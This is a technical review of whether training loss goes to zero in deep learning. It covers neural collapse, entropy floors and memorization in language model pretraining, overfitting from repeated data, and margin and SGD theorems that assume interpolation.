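|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 → 0.004 | 81 times | 26% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.85 → 0.002 | 242 times | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 → 0.034 | 61 times | 24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 → 0.0013 | 14 times | 56% |

The features drew together while their correlation patterns became less consistent. The distances between the patterns of different classes were also very uneven, unlike the distances between class means under NC2. Units that were inactive for only some classes inflated these distances. Excluding the most affected units weakened both effects without eliminating them, though this left only 161 units on CIFAR-100.

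These findings do not contradict NC1, because correlations do not depend on scale. Shrinking every deviation from the class mean by a factor of 1,000 divides the within-class variance by a million and leaves every correlation unchanged. The correlations describe the small variation that remains. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto used one random split per run and tested only ReLU networks with squared loss, so the effect may depend on those choices.

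### Test accuracy and transfer

Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy and robustness to adversarial changes usually kept improving during the terminal phase, though accuracy fell for a few combinations of network and data set. Mixon and colleagues give a geometric reason why collapse could help. If a new example's features land near the mean of its class, spreading the means evenly lets the features deviate the most before they are closer to another class's mean. With three centred means of length 1, a feature vector can move 0.87 from its class mean in any direction before another mean is closer.

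This helps only if new examples land near the right mean, and collapse on the training set does not guarantee that they will. Networks that fit random labels also collapse, yet they predict new labels no better than chance. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, all three optimisers produced collapse, but test accuracy clearly differed between them. *CÆNL* cites a similar theoretical result by Hong and Ling, in which collapse occurs alongside poor generalisation when the signal in the data is weak.

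Whether test features collapse depends partly on how much collapse is required. In AIhub's interview *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), the researchers report that test features do collapse, "but at a much slower rate". *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a ResNet-18 whose test features fail to collapse on CIFAR-10. Complete collapse would put the features of every test example exactly at the mean of its true class, where the nearest-mean rule makes no mistakes. A network with any test errors therefore cannot have fully collapsed test features in this sense. The paper also presents settings in which stronger collapse on the training set goes with worse test performance, both on the original task and after transfer to a new one.

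Transfer can suffer because collapse discards differences within classes. If all training images of dogs have the same feature vector, no classifier on those features can tell their breeds apart. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto note that other researchers have linked collapse to successful transfer to new classes, so the effect of collapse may depend on how closely the new task resembles the old one.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) trained a small vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes and compared the features of its encoder with those of a projector placed after it. The projector's features were more collapsed, with an NC1 measure of 2.7 against 5.8. Averaged over eight other data sets, they had a higher transfer error (63.5% against 52.6%) but a lower error in detecting images from outside the training classes (83.2% against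 90.9%).

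## Why language models do not reach zero loss in pretraining

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens of its vocabulary. In pretraining, every position in the text is one training example, with the preceding tokens (the context) as the input and the next token as the label. On large corpora, the training loss ends well above one nat per token. The model cannot fit the training set mainly because these corpora contain far more information than its weights can store. Language is also partly unpredictable, but that alone would not stop a model from fitting a fixed training set.

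### Two loss floors for text

The first lower bound on the loss applies to new text. If several words could come next, no model can predict the actual one with certainty. The lowest possible expected loss on unseen text is the conditional entropy of the next token, or the entropy of language, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) notes.

The second floor applies to the training set. It is the empirical conditional entropy, and it is positive only if the same context occurs with different next tokens. Longer contexts repeat less often, so the floor falls as the context grows. Take the nine-word text "the dog barked the dog slept the cat slept":

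| Words of context | Contexts with more than one next word | Lowest training loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the empty context | 1.52 |
| 1 | "the", "dog" | 0.41 |
| 2 | "the dog" | 0.20 |
| 3 | none | 0 |

Real training usually cuts text into windows of T tokens and predicts each token from everything before it in the window. The first few tokens of a window have short contexts, which do repeat, so the floor is not exactly zero. Its value is easy to calculate if all N windows are different. A model gives each window a probability, the product of its token probabilities, and these N probabilities add up to at most 1. The average loss per window is therefore at least log N, and the floor per token is

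(log N)/T.

For 15 trillion tokens in windows of 4,096, this is 0.005 nats. Duplicate windows lower it further.

Thrampoulidis considers it improbable in practice that every context has only one next token. That is right for short contexts, but across a whole context window, so few contexts have more than one next token that they hardly affect the average loss. In *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026) found that longer contexts lowered both training and test loss on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, but typically lowered training loss more.

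### Estimates of the entropy of language

Nobody can compute the entropy of language directly, so researchers extrapolate from trained models. The usual formula, named after the Chinchilla model, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is now the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The second and third terms vanish for an infinitely large model with infinite data, and only E remains. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) gives the common reading of E as the entropy of natural text.

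*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates an irreducible loss of 0.593 bits per byte by extrapolating from the losses of publicly released models. The best model measured, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. If a token covers about four bytes, these losses are 1.64 and 1.77 nats per token. The calculations below use 1.7 nats per token as a round illustrative value.

The estimate assumes contexts of 512 bytes, and more context would probably lower it. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) fits a power law to how next-token entropy initially falls as context length grows. The entropy of language therefore depends on the kind of text and the amount of context.

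E is also hard to separate from the rest of the formula. When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six Pythia models with and without a constant term, the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two. The value of E depends on what is held fixed. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained larger and larger models on the same 200 million tokens and extrapolated their loss to a limit of 3.43 nats. That limit is specific to their training recipe and that amount of text, and averaging the logits of many separately trained models lowered it to 3.27 nats.

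Some scaling laws have a loss limit close to zero. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) obtains a substantial limit when it fits the Chinchilla formula and a near-zero one when it fits a newer formula, Farseer. It defends the near-zero limit by arguing that a long, unique context has an empirical entropy of zero. This argument holds for the training set but not for new text, where an unseen context may still have several plausible continuations.

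### Why one pass leaves the loss high

If a model sees each text only once, its developers record the loss at each step on a batch it has not yet trained on, so the expected loss cannot fall below the entropy of language.

The training loss, strictly speaking, is the loss the finished model would have if it were run over its training set again. This could be lower, but only to the extent that the weights have stored the particular texts. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At their estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 29 billion bits. At 1.7 nats (2.45 bits) per token, the training text contains about 37 trillion bits, nearly 1,300 times as much.

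A coding argument turns this ratio into a bound on the loss. Suppose someone transmits the training set by sending the weights first and then the text, compressed with the model's predictions. The compressed text takes as many bits as the total training loss, expressed in bits. On average, the whole message cannot be shorter than the entropy of the text. The expected training loss per token can therefore be below the entropy of language by at most

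(bits in the weights) / (number of tokens).

If a model stores 3.6 bits of text in each of its 8 billion weights, memorization can lower its training loss by 0.0013 nats. Even if all 16 bits of every weight stored text, the reduction would be only 0.006 nats. The model's training loss is therefore almost the same as its loss on new text, although the lowest possible loss on the training set is close to zero. This argument relies on the assumption that the windows are independent draws. Passages that occur many times in the corpus are an exception, because a model can memorize them.

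Experiments by Morris and colleagues on real text are consistent with this. They tried to tell from the loss alone whether a 64-token sequence had been in the training set, and scored the guesses with F1, which is about 0.5 for random guessing in their set-up. For a model with 1.56 billion parameters, the score was 0.96 after training on 19 million sequences, or 0.8 tokens per parameter, but only 0.55 after training on 171 million sequences, or 7 tokens per parameter. By comparison, the Llama model was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter.

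They also gave models the first 32 tokens of training sequences and checked whether the models reproduced the rest word for word. Models trained on very small datasets completed every sequence. Models trained on large datasets without duplicates completed training sequences hardly more often than unseen ones, so their remaining successes came from predictable text.

### Matching frequencies and excluding tokens

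When contexts repeat, reaching the minimum loss (the empirical entropy) is more complicated than separating classes. Thrampoulidis groups the training data into m distinct contexts, each with the frequencies of the tokens that follow it, and shows that two conditions are together sufficient for a linear head on fixed features to approach that minimum.

The first condition is that, for any two tokens that follow a context in the training data, the difference between their logits must equal the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies after that context. If "dog" follows a context three times and "cat" once, the logit of "dog" must be higher than that of "cat" by log 3, about 1.1.

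The second condition concerns tokens that never follow a given context. Their probability should be zero, which softmax cannot produce with finite logits. The head's weights must therefore be able to grow in a direction that lowers the logits of all these tokens relative to those of the tokens that do occur, without changing the logit differences among the tokens that do occur. The same direction must work for every context.

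Suppose the vocabulary has just one more token, "ran", which never follows this context. If the logits are log 3 for "dog", 0 for "cat" and −γ for "ran", the loss is

0.562 + log(1 + e^(−γ)/4),

where 0.562 is the entropy of the frequencies ¾ and ¼.

| γ | Loss | Excess over the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.785 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.596 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.564 | 0.0017 |
| 10 | 0.562 | 0.00001 |

Under gradient descent with small steps, the part of the weights that sets the frequencies converges, while the part that excludes tokens grows without limit, as happens on partly separable data. If every context has only one next token, the first condition always holds and the second becomes ordinary linear separability.

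The first condition can fail even when every token follows every context. Suppose the features are one-dimensional, with the value 1 for one context and 2 for another, and the head has no biases. The logit difference between two tokens is then twice as large in the second context as in the first. If "dog" is twice as frequent as "cat" after the first context, a head that matches this ratio must make "dog" four times as probable as "cat" after the second, regardless of their actual frequencies there.

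Both problems disappear when the features of distinct contexts are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as contexts. A linear head can then fit any targets, so it can produce the right log-frequencies and exclude the other tokens. Thrampoulidis states the result for more dimensions than contexts, where there are infinitely many solutions.

Real language models have far fewer feature dimensions than their training data has distinct contexts. The largest model that Kim and colleagues trained had 1.4 billion parameters but only 2,048 feature dimensions. Even their small corpus of 200 million tokens has almost that many distinct contexts, or nearly 100,000 per dimension.

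The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a network also learns its features. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer with 128 dimensions on simplified children's stories. The data had a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 3,050 contexts, of which about 400 were distinct. The loss came within about 0.0001 of the empirical entropy, even though there were about three times as many distinct contexts as dimensions.

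### The rank of the output layer

Even if the earlier layers can produce any features, the feature dimension d can still limit which predictions the model can make. The logits of all V tokens in all m contexts form a V × m matrix, which is the product of the head's V × d weight matrix and the d × m matrix of features, so its rank is at most d. Since adding a constant to all logits of a context doesn't change the predictions, V − 1 dimensions are enough for any set of predictions. The small transformer of Zhao and colleagues met this requirement, with 128 dimensions for 104 tokens. Large models usually have tens of thousands of tokens or more but only thousands of dimensions, which restricts the sets of predictions they can represent. This restriction is known as the softmax bottleneck.

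Suppose, for example, that there are four tokens, and that for each of the six possible pairs there is a context followed by either token with equal probability. For the loss on a context to approach its floor, the feature vector must give those two tokens the same logit and the other two lower logits. Without biases, this is possible only if the two tokens' weight vectors are joined by an edge of the convex hull of all four weight vectors. In two dimensions the hull has at most four edges, so the loss on at least two of the six contexts cannot approach its floor. Three dimensions are enough, because the four weight vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron, which has six edges.

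The restriction matters much less when each context has one next token. Two dimensions are then enough for a vocabulary of any size, because if the weight vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, a feature vector pointing at one of them gives that token the highest logit. But with 150,000 tokens and vectors of length 1, that logit is only about 10⁻⁹ higher than the neighbouring token's, so the weights or features would have to be enormous to bring the loss near zero. More dimensions allow larger gaps. The output layer can therefore raise the minimum loss on short contexts with many continuations, but it does not in principle prevent a model from fitting a training set of long, distinct contexts.

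### Collapse in language models

Neural collapse takes a different form when a context has several next tokens. Zhao and colleagues predict that two contexts followed by the same set of tokens will have features that point in the same direction, even if the tokens' frequencies differ between the contexts. This subspace collapse, as they call it, follows from the two conditions, because the part of the logits that keeps growing depends only on which tokens follow a context, and the tokens' frequencies affect only the part that stays finite.

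For example, two contexts might have the features (γ, 1) and (γ, −1), where the first coordinate excludes tokens and the second sets the frequencies. The cosine between them is (γ² − 1)/(γ² + 1), which is 0 at γ = 1 and 0.98 at γ = 10. As γ grows, the features become nearly parallel, but the second coordinate still distinguishes the contexts.

The features of the four-layer transformer showed this pattern, as did those of a twelve-layer transformer trained on 100 stories. In the larger network, contexts with no next token in common also had weakly correlated features. For this network, Zhao and colleagues compared the features with an approximation based on which tokens follow each context, because the full prediction required too much computation.

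Their theory assumes that the features are unconstrained, that they have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, and that the training loss reaches the empirical entropy. Ordinary pretraining does not meet the last two assumptions, so there is little reason to expect the complete pattern in a large language model.

### Many passes over scarce text

Training loss can fall well below the entropy of language if the training set is small and repeated often enough. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, showed this with artificial text whose entropy they could calculate exactly. Each token depended only on the one before it. They trained transformers on 2 million such tokens for 8,000 steps, and in every run the training loss fell far below the entropy of the source.

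A transformer can do this because it sees the whole preceding sequence, which is almost always unique. It can use otherwise irrelevant earlier tokens to recognise the passage and recall what came next. A model that saw only the previous token could hardly have done so, since each token occurs many times with different successors. Such recall is useless on new sequences, where the loss rose after an early minimum. In a run with abundant data, that rise was at most 0.004 nats.

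Three studies of real text used training sets small enough for the models to store. The table uses the lowest loss on held-out text in each study as a rough estimate of the information per token. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, used filtered web text, as did Kim and colleagues. The row for Shin and Kim is for their Korean web text.

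| Study | Parameters | Training tokens | Information divided by capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and Kim | 336 million | 7.4 million | 0.04 |
| Chen and colleagues | 150 million | 75 million | 0.8 |
| Kim and colleagues | 300 million | 200 million | 0.9 |
| Llama 3 example | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,300 |

Held-out loss overestimates the text's entropy, so the true ratios in the first three rows are lower than shown. In principle, all three models had enough capacity to store their training text.

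Kim and colleagues report that more passes over the training data always lowered the training loss, while the loss on held-out text eventually rose. In the run by Chen and colleagues, held-out loss was lowest, at 4.015 nats, on the 16th pass. It then rose steadily until the 100th, ending well above its value after a single pass. The held-out loss of Shin and Kim's model was lowest, at 4.91 nats, after about four passes and had risen by roughly 2.5 nats when training ended after about 22.

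A simple calculation shows how memorisation can cause such a rise. Suppose that in some contexts the next token is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The best possible loss is 0.61. A model that has memorised its training examples may treat a new context like one particular old one and give that example's token a probability of 0.99. That token is correct 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and the model's expected loss is 1.94. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports a pattern consistent with this calculation. Over up to 180 passes through scarce domain text, the loss on predictable tokens stayed near zero, while the loss on unpredictable ones first fell and then rose markedly.

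A few repetitions do little harm. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated with fresh data for models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after four or five passes when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Compared with training on the same amount of fresh text, repetition raised the held-out loss by about

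0.0203 z^1.07 bits per byte, with z = (R − 1)N/U,

where R is the number of passes, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. Sixteen passes over 200 million tokens with 300 million parameters give z = 22.5 and a penalty of 0.57 bits per byte, nearly as much as the estimated entropy of language itself. For two passes over a billion tokens with 100 million parameters, the penalty is below 0.002.

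Larger models overfit sooner on a fixed set of text. In further runs by Chai and Xiong, the best number of passes over the text fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion, but it barely changed when the amount of unique text grew in proportion to the model. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), based on hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters, likewise adds to the Chinchilla formula a penalty that grows with model size and repetition.

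*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that when only part of the data was repeated, held-out loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. One plausible reason is that, if the total number of repeated tokens is fixed, text repeated a few times is almost as good as fresh text, while text repeated very many times comes from a tiny set that takes up little of the model's capacity.

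Regularisation can reduce the harm to performance on new text. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. Chen and colleagues replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones, which lowered the best held-out loss from 4.015 to 3.841 nats and delayed it to the 28th pass. In two of Shin and Kim's artificial sources, random token replacement removed about 60% of the rise in held-out loss, but training loss stayed about the same or fell, and the models reproduced more of their training text word for word. Models with very low training loss can therefore perform quite differently on new text.

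### Fine-tuning to near-zero loss

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model, often on a dataset that is tiny compared with the model's capacity. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) deliberately overfitted four language models in this way. They trained on 2,000 fiction passages of 256 tokens for 20 epochs, with a small learning rate and no weight decay. The training loss came close to zero. By the formula above, the floor for 2,000 different passages of this length is at most 0.03 nats per token.

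The average held-out loss of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 2.57 to 4.63 nats on 300 texts from Wikipedia, fiction and news. The average probability of its top prediction increased from 48% to 74%, without a matching rise in accuracy.

Yet the models wrote better text with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token and tends to make ordinary models fall into loops. Carlsson and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of each of the 300 texts and had three people compare each continuation with the original. The table gives the percentage of judgements that rated the model's text as equal or better, for texts of 256 tokens in all. The middle column shows results for random sampling restricted to likely tokens.

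| Model | Original, greedy | Original, sampled | Overfitted, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 4.9 | 21.1 | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 17.1 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 25.6 | 38.5 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 34.4 | not tested | 52.4 |

The overfitted models mostly did not copy text from the fine-tuning set. Fewer than 2% of their texts shared more than ten consecutive tokens with it, and blocking such overlaps hardly changed the ratings. The choice of data did affect the results, and Llama 3.1 did best after fine-tuning on news, even when it continued fiction. Fine-tuning on the same passages in a different order changed about 30% of the top predictions.

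The loss and the ratings measure different things. Cross-entropy heavily penalises a model for giving the actual next word a low probability, even if the word it favoured would also have made a good sentence. The ratings compare whole continuations and do not measure whether the model's probabilities are accurate or its knowledge is intact.

Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, tested whether overfitting only makes predictions sharper. They trained TinyLlama on 2,000 samples for 260 passes, then divided the original model's logits by a constant so that its predictions were, on average, as sharp as the overfitted model's. Rescaling cannot change which token ranks first, and the rescaled model's output remained repetitive, with 60% of word pairs being repeats, compared with 14% for the overfitted model. The overfitted model's top-ranked token differed from the original's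 in 43% of cases, and the original model had ranked some of those tokens below tenth. Li and colleagues obtained a similar effect by training small added matrices in only the last five layers. It is still unclear why near-zero loss on so few passages should improve the ranking of tokens in other text.

### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often train language models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a person, program or other model scores them. Zero loss has no comparable meaning at this stage. The training set is not fixed, because the answers come from the model and change as it learns. A prompt also has no single correct next token, since many different answers can earn the full score.

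The training loss does not measure distance from a target either. A common method samples several answers to a prompt, scores them, and gives each answer a weight equal to its score minus the average score. If two of eight answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers get a weight of 0.75 and the others −0.25. Training then raises the probability of answers with positive weights and lowers the probability of those with negative weights. The loss is usually calculated by multiplying each weight by the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, averaging the results, and reversing the sign. Before the update, every ratio is 1 and the weights add up to zero, so the loss is zero however good or bad the model is.

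The share of training problems that the model fails is closer to a training error, and it can reach zero. All answers to a prompt then have the same score, so the weights on those answers are all zero and the gradient vanishes. But the model may still spread its probability over many correct answers, so the cross-entropy on any one of them can remain large.

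## Why theorists assume that training loss goes to zero

Many theorems about deep learning assume that training loss goes to zero, even though language models stay far from zero loss in pretraining. Often the theorems only need the loss to fall below some positive threshold. Theorists use the assumption to work out which of many perfect fits training finds, how quickly training finds it, and how well it predicts new examples.

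### Margins that keep growing

Gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the largest-margin separator if the data are linearly separable. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) proves a similar result for homogeneous deep networks. A network is homogeneous of order M if multiplying all its weights θ by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c^M. ReLU networks without biases are homogeneous, with M equal to the number of layers. Scaling up all the weights therefore increases the margins without changing any prediction, so Lyu and Li divide the smallest margin by ‖θ‖^M and study this normalised margin.

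Let q_i be the margin on example i in a two-class problem, and let S = Σ exp(−q_i) be the total exponential loss, which is closely related to cross-entropy. Lyu and Li's theorem assumes that S falls below 1 at some time. Every term is then below 1, so every margin is positive. For cross-entropy, the threshold is log 2 for the total loss, or (log 2)/n for the average loss, and a loss below it guarantees zero training error. Lyu and Li note in a footnote that their assumption "does NOT mean the training loss is 0".

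The proof is short for infinitely small steps. Write ρ for ‖θ‖. Homogeneity gives θ · ∇q_i = Mq_i, and each q_i is at least log(1/S), so

ρ dρ/dt = M Σ q_i exp(−q_i) ≥ M S log(1/S).

The loss falls at the rate ‖dθ/dt‖², which is at least (dρ/dt)². Combining the two inequalities gives

d/dt log log(1/S) ≥ M d/dt log ρ,

so log(1/S)/ρ^M never decreases. This quantity differs from the normalised margin by at most (log n)/ρ^M, which vanishes as the weights grow. The assumption S < 1 is necessary here because otherwise log(1/S) is not positive.

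The two-weight network with output abx has order 2. Suppose it trains on x = 1 with label +1, starting from (a, b) = (2, ½). Its normalised margin, ab/(a² + b²), is at most ½. Training keeps a² − b² constant.

| Output ab | Total loss S | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.49 |

At (0, 0), where this network got stuck in an earlier example, S is exactly 1, so the assumption excludes that point.

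Lyu and Li prove, rather than assume, that once the loss is below the threshold it goes to zero, at the rate 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/M)), while the weight norm grows like (log t)^(1/M). Any direction that the weights approach satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for maximising the normalised margin, but it may not give the largest possible margin. For ReLU networks, the proof covers only training with infinitely small steps.

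The argument requires the training loss to fall below the threshold, and zero training error does not guarantee this. The convolutional network described earlier finished training with no errors on CIFAR-10, but its loss was still above the threshold. If a network misclassifies any training example, its smallest margin is not positive, so the argument does not apply.

### Convergence in direction

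Weights that grow without limit could also keep changing direction, so that the network's predictions never settle. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which the weights circle forever. In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) ruled this out for homogeneous networks built from standard layers, under the same threshold on the loss. They proved that the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length, so the direction converges, and so does the normalised margin of every training example. In their experiments on CIFAR images, the margins settled both in a homogeneous version of AlexNet and in a DenseNet, which the theorem does not cover because it has biases and skip connections.

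*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* extends both results to many networks with residual connections, at the price of a stricter threshold. Consider the output a(b + 1)x, where the added 1 is a skip connection. The part abx has order 2 and the part ax has order 1. For inputs of size at most 1, the general condition becomes

S < exp(−‖θ‖),

which is 0.05 when the weights have norm 3. The condition ensures that the order-2 part dominates. A network that separates the data through its highest-order part can always meet it by scaling up its weights, because that part grows faster than the rest.

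### What the optimiser decides

After a network fits its training data, its weights can still move in many directions that lead to zero loss, and the labels do not determine which one training takes. For example, suppose a linear score w · x is trained on one example, x = (3, 1), with label +1, and the weights start at zero. Gradient descent moves the weights along (3, 1), while sign gradient descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, moves them along (1, 1). Both send the loss to zero, but on the new input (1, −2) the first direction gives a score of 1 and the second gives −1.

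*Flavors of Margin* (2024) proves that, for homogeneous networks, each steepest descent method tends to maximise a margin that measures the weights in the method's own norm. That norm is the ordinary length for gradient descent and the size of the largest single weight for sign gradient descent.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, behaves much like sign gradient descent, but can stop doing so late in training. Early proofs showed that Adam maximises the same margin as gradient descent. According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), later authors objected that these proofs depend on a small constant in Adam's formula that hardly matters in practice. Without this constant, and with step sizes that shrink fast enough, Adam maximises the same margin as sign gradient descent.

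*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) studied slower schedules. In deep linear networks with M layers, no fixed norm of the weights explains where Adam ends up if the step size is proportional to t^α with α > 1/M − ½. This includes constant steps for three or more layers. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of its past gradient sizes. Under these schedules, late gradients contribute a vanishing share of that average, so early training fixes the relative scaling of the weights. The final direction therefore depends on the starting weights.

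Gronich and Vardi assume that the loss goes to zero and that the normalised margin stays above some positive value. They argue that this is natural because they want to learn which perfect fit the optimiser reaches. The first assumption can be replaced by the assumption that the loss stays small enough for long enough.

*Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) notes that logistic regression has a single finite minimiser if no part of the data is separable. Every optimiser that reaches this minimiser ends at the same weights, so the margin theorems aren't needed to predict them.

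### Fast stochastic gradient descent

Fitting every example also removes the noise from stochastic gradient descent. Suppose a model has one weight w and every example has the loss ½(w − 1)². With a step size of 0.5, each step halves the distance to the solution, whichever example it uses. Now suppose half the examples have their minimum at 1.1 and the other half at 0.9. The best weight is still 1, but any step from there moves the weight away. In the long run, the average loss stays 0.0017 above its minimum of 0.005. A step size of 0.05 reduces this excess to 0.00013 but makes the initial progress much slower.

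In *The Power of Interpolation*, Ma, Bassily and Belkin (2017) prove that stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size reduces the expected training loss exponentially. They assume that one setting of the weights gives every example zero loss, that each example's loss is smooth and convex, and that the average loss curves upwards in every direction. They also find a critical batch size. Below it, one step with m examples is nearly equivalent to m steps with one example, and above it, larger batches hardly help.

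This result degrades gradually when a perfect fit is impossible. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, bound the expected excess loss after T steps of size η, up to constants and logarithmic factors, by

1/(ηT) + ησ*²,

where σ*² is the average squared length of the individual gradients at the best weights. It is zero when those weights fit every example, and otherwise the second term remains. Choosing the step size for a known T gives a bound of order 1/T + σ*/√T, so a little noise matters only in long runs. The proof requires smooth convex losses, which excludes most deep networks.

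Vaswani, Bach and Schmidt (2018), in *Fast and Faster Convergence of SGD for Over-Parameterized Models*, assume that the average squared length of the individual gradients is at most a constant C times the squared length of their mean. Every individual gradient is therefore zero wherever the mean gradient is zero. Under this growth condition, even without convexity, the smallest expected squared gradient length over k steps of SGD falls like 1/k, compared with 1/√k in general. If the loss also satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the decrease is exponential.

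Only some of these theorems apply to cross-entropy on separable data. Ma et al. and Schliserman & Koren assume that some finite weights minimise the loss, but here none do. The growth condition does hold, with C = n/γ², for a two-class linear classifier with margin γ and inputs of length at most 1, because the individual gradients all have a component in the same direction and so cannot cancel.

Zero training error alone does not provide any of these guarantees, because correctly classified examples can still have large, conflicting gradients. When these gradients conflict strongly, stochastic gradient descent needs shrinking step sizes and converges at its usual, slower rates.

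### Good and bad perfect fits

Mücke and Steinwart prove that a predictor that fits the training data perfectly can do very well or very badly on new examples, by constructing one of each kind. For the good predictor, they divide the input space into small cubes and predict the average training label in each cube, or the majority label for classification. With suitably sized cubes, this predictor approaches the best possible one as the data grow. They then correct the prediction in a tiny region around each training point so that the predictor fits the training data perfectly. For the bad predictor, they reverse the sign of the prediction in every cube and again correct it only near the training points.

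Suppose that every point between −1 and 1 has the label +1 and that 100 well-spaced training points lie in this interval. A function that equals +1 on the whole interval is always correct. A function that equals +1 within 0.0001 of each training point and −1 elsewhere also has no training error, but it is wrong on 99% of new points. ReLU networks with two hidden layers can represent both kinds of function if the layers have at least 4dn and 2n units for n examples in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that is 614 million and 100,000 units, so the construction is only of theoretical interest. Validation data can distinguish the two functions even though their training loss cannot.

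This result does not require exact interpolation. If each correction is slightly too small, the training loss stays slightly positive, the training error is still zero, and the network's predictions away from the training examples are almost unchanged. A network that is too small cannot correct individual examples this way. For such a network, the classical bounds that *Fit without fear* reviews keep the test loss within about √(capacity/n) of the training loss, where capacity measures how many different functions the network can represent and n is the number of training examples.

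Guarantees that a perfectly fitted network will have low test loss must take into account how training found its weights. Taheri and Thrampoulidis assume that weights near the starting point achieve an arbitrarily small training loss, and that their distance from that point grows only logarithmically as the target loss shrinks. Under these assumptions, gradient descent on a wide two-layer network reaches a test loss of order 1/n after about n steps, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples.

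Their general theorems also apply when the loss is positive. Suppose the reference weights have a training loss of 0.01 and lie at a distance of 5 from the initial weights. With a step size of 1, the theorems cover up to 2,500 steps. For a wide enough network, the training loss is then at most 0.045. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the activation's slope is at most 1, the expected gap between test and training loss is at most 600/n for n training examples, or 0.012 for 50,000. A higher reference loss reduces the number of steps the theorems cover and weakens the bound on the training loss, whether or not the reference weights misclassify any examples.

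### How realistic the assumption is

The main evidence for the assumption comes from labelled data sets that are small compared with the networks trained on them. Such data rarely contain identical inputs with conflicting labels, and ordinary image networks can fit even random labels. Ma and colleagues also say that practitioners often aim for a near-perfect fit and then add regularisation. *Fit without fear* quotes advice from a 2017 tutorial by the deep learning researcher Ruslan Salakhutdinov: "you want to make sure you hit the zero training error". This advice concerns training error, but the theorems about stochastic gradient descent also require the gradients to vanish.

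Many training recipes keep the loss above zero by design, for example through weight decay or label smoothing, so the margin theorems do not apply directly. For weight decay, however, Lyu and Li cite a proof that the direction of a homogeneous network's best penalised weights approaches the largest-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Marion and Bartlett, 2025) shows that large steps also speed up training on separable data with a weight penalty, where the minimiser is finite and the loss therefore stays above zero.

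Another objection is that reaching zero loss may be undesirable when labels are noisy. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies normally distributed features with at least as many dimensions as examples, and labels that remain partly random given the features. If gradient descent stops at a well-chosen time, its predicted probabilities approach the true label probabilities as the number of examples grows. If training continues forever, the expected cross-entropy on new examples grows without limit, because the weights keep growing while the classifier still gets some new examples wrong. For many such problems, any classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many examples to approach the lowest possible error rate, whereas early stopping needs only polynomially many.

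Defenders can reply that carefully labelled images contain much less noise, and that the assumption is a description of a common outcome of training, not a recommendation. *Fit without fear* accepts that good predictions don't require interpolation and that early stopping is typical, but argues that modern networks are closer to interpolation than to the classical setting, in which training and test loss nearly match.

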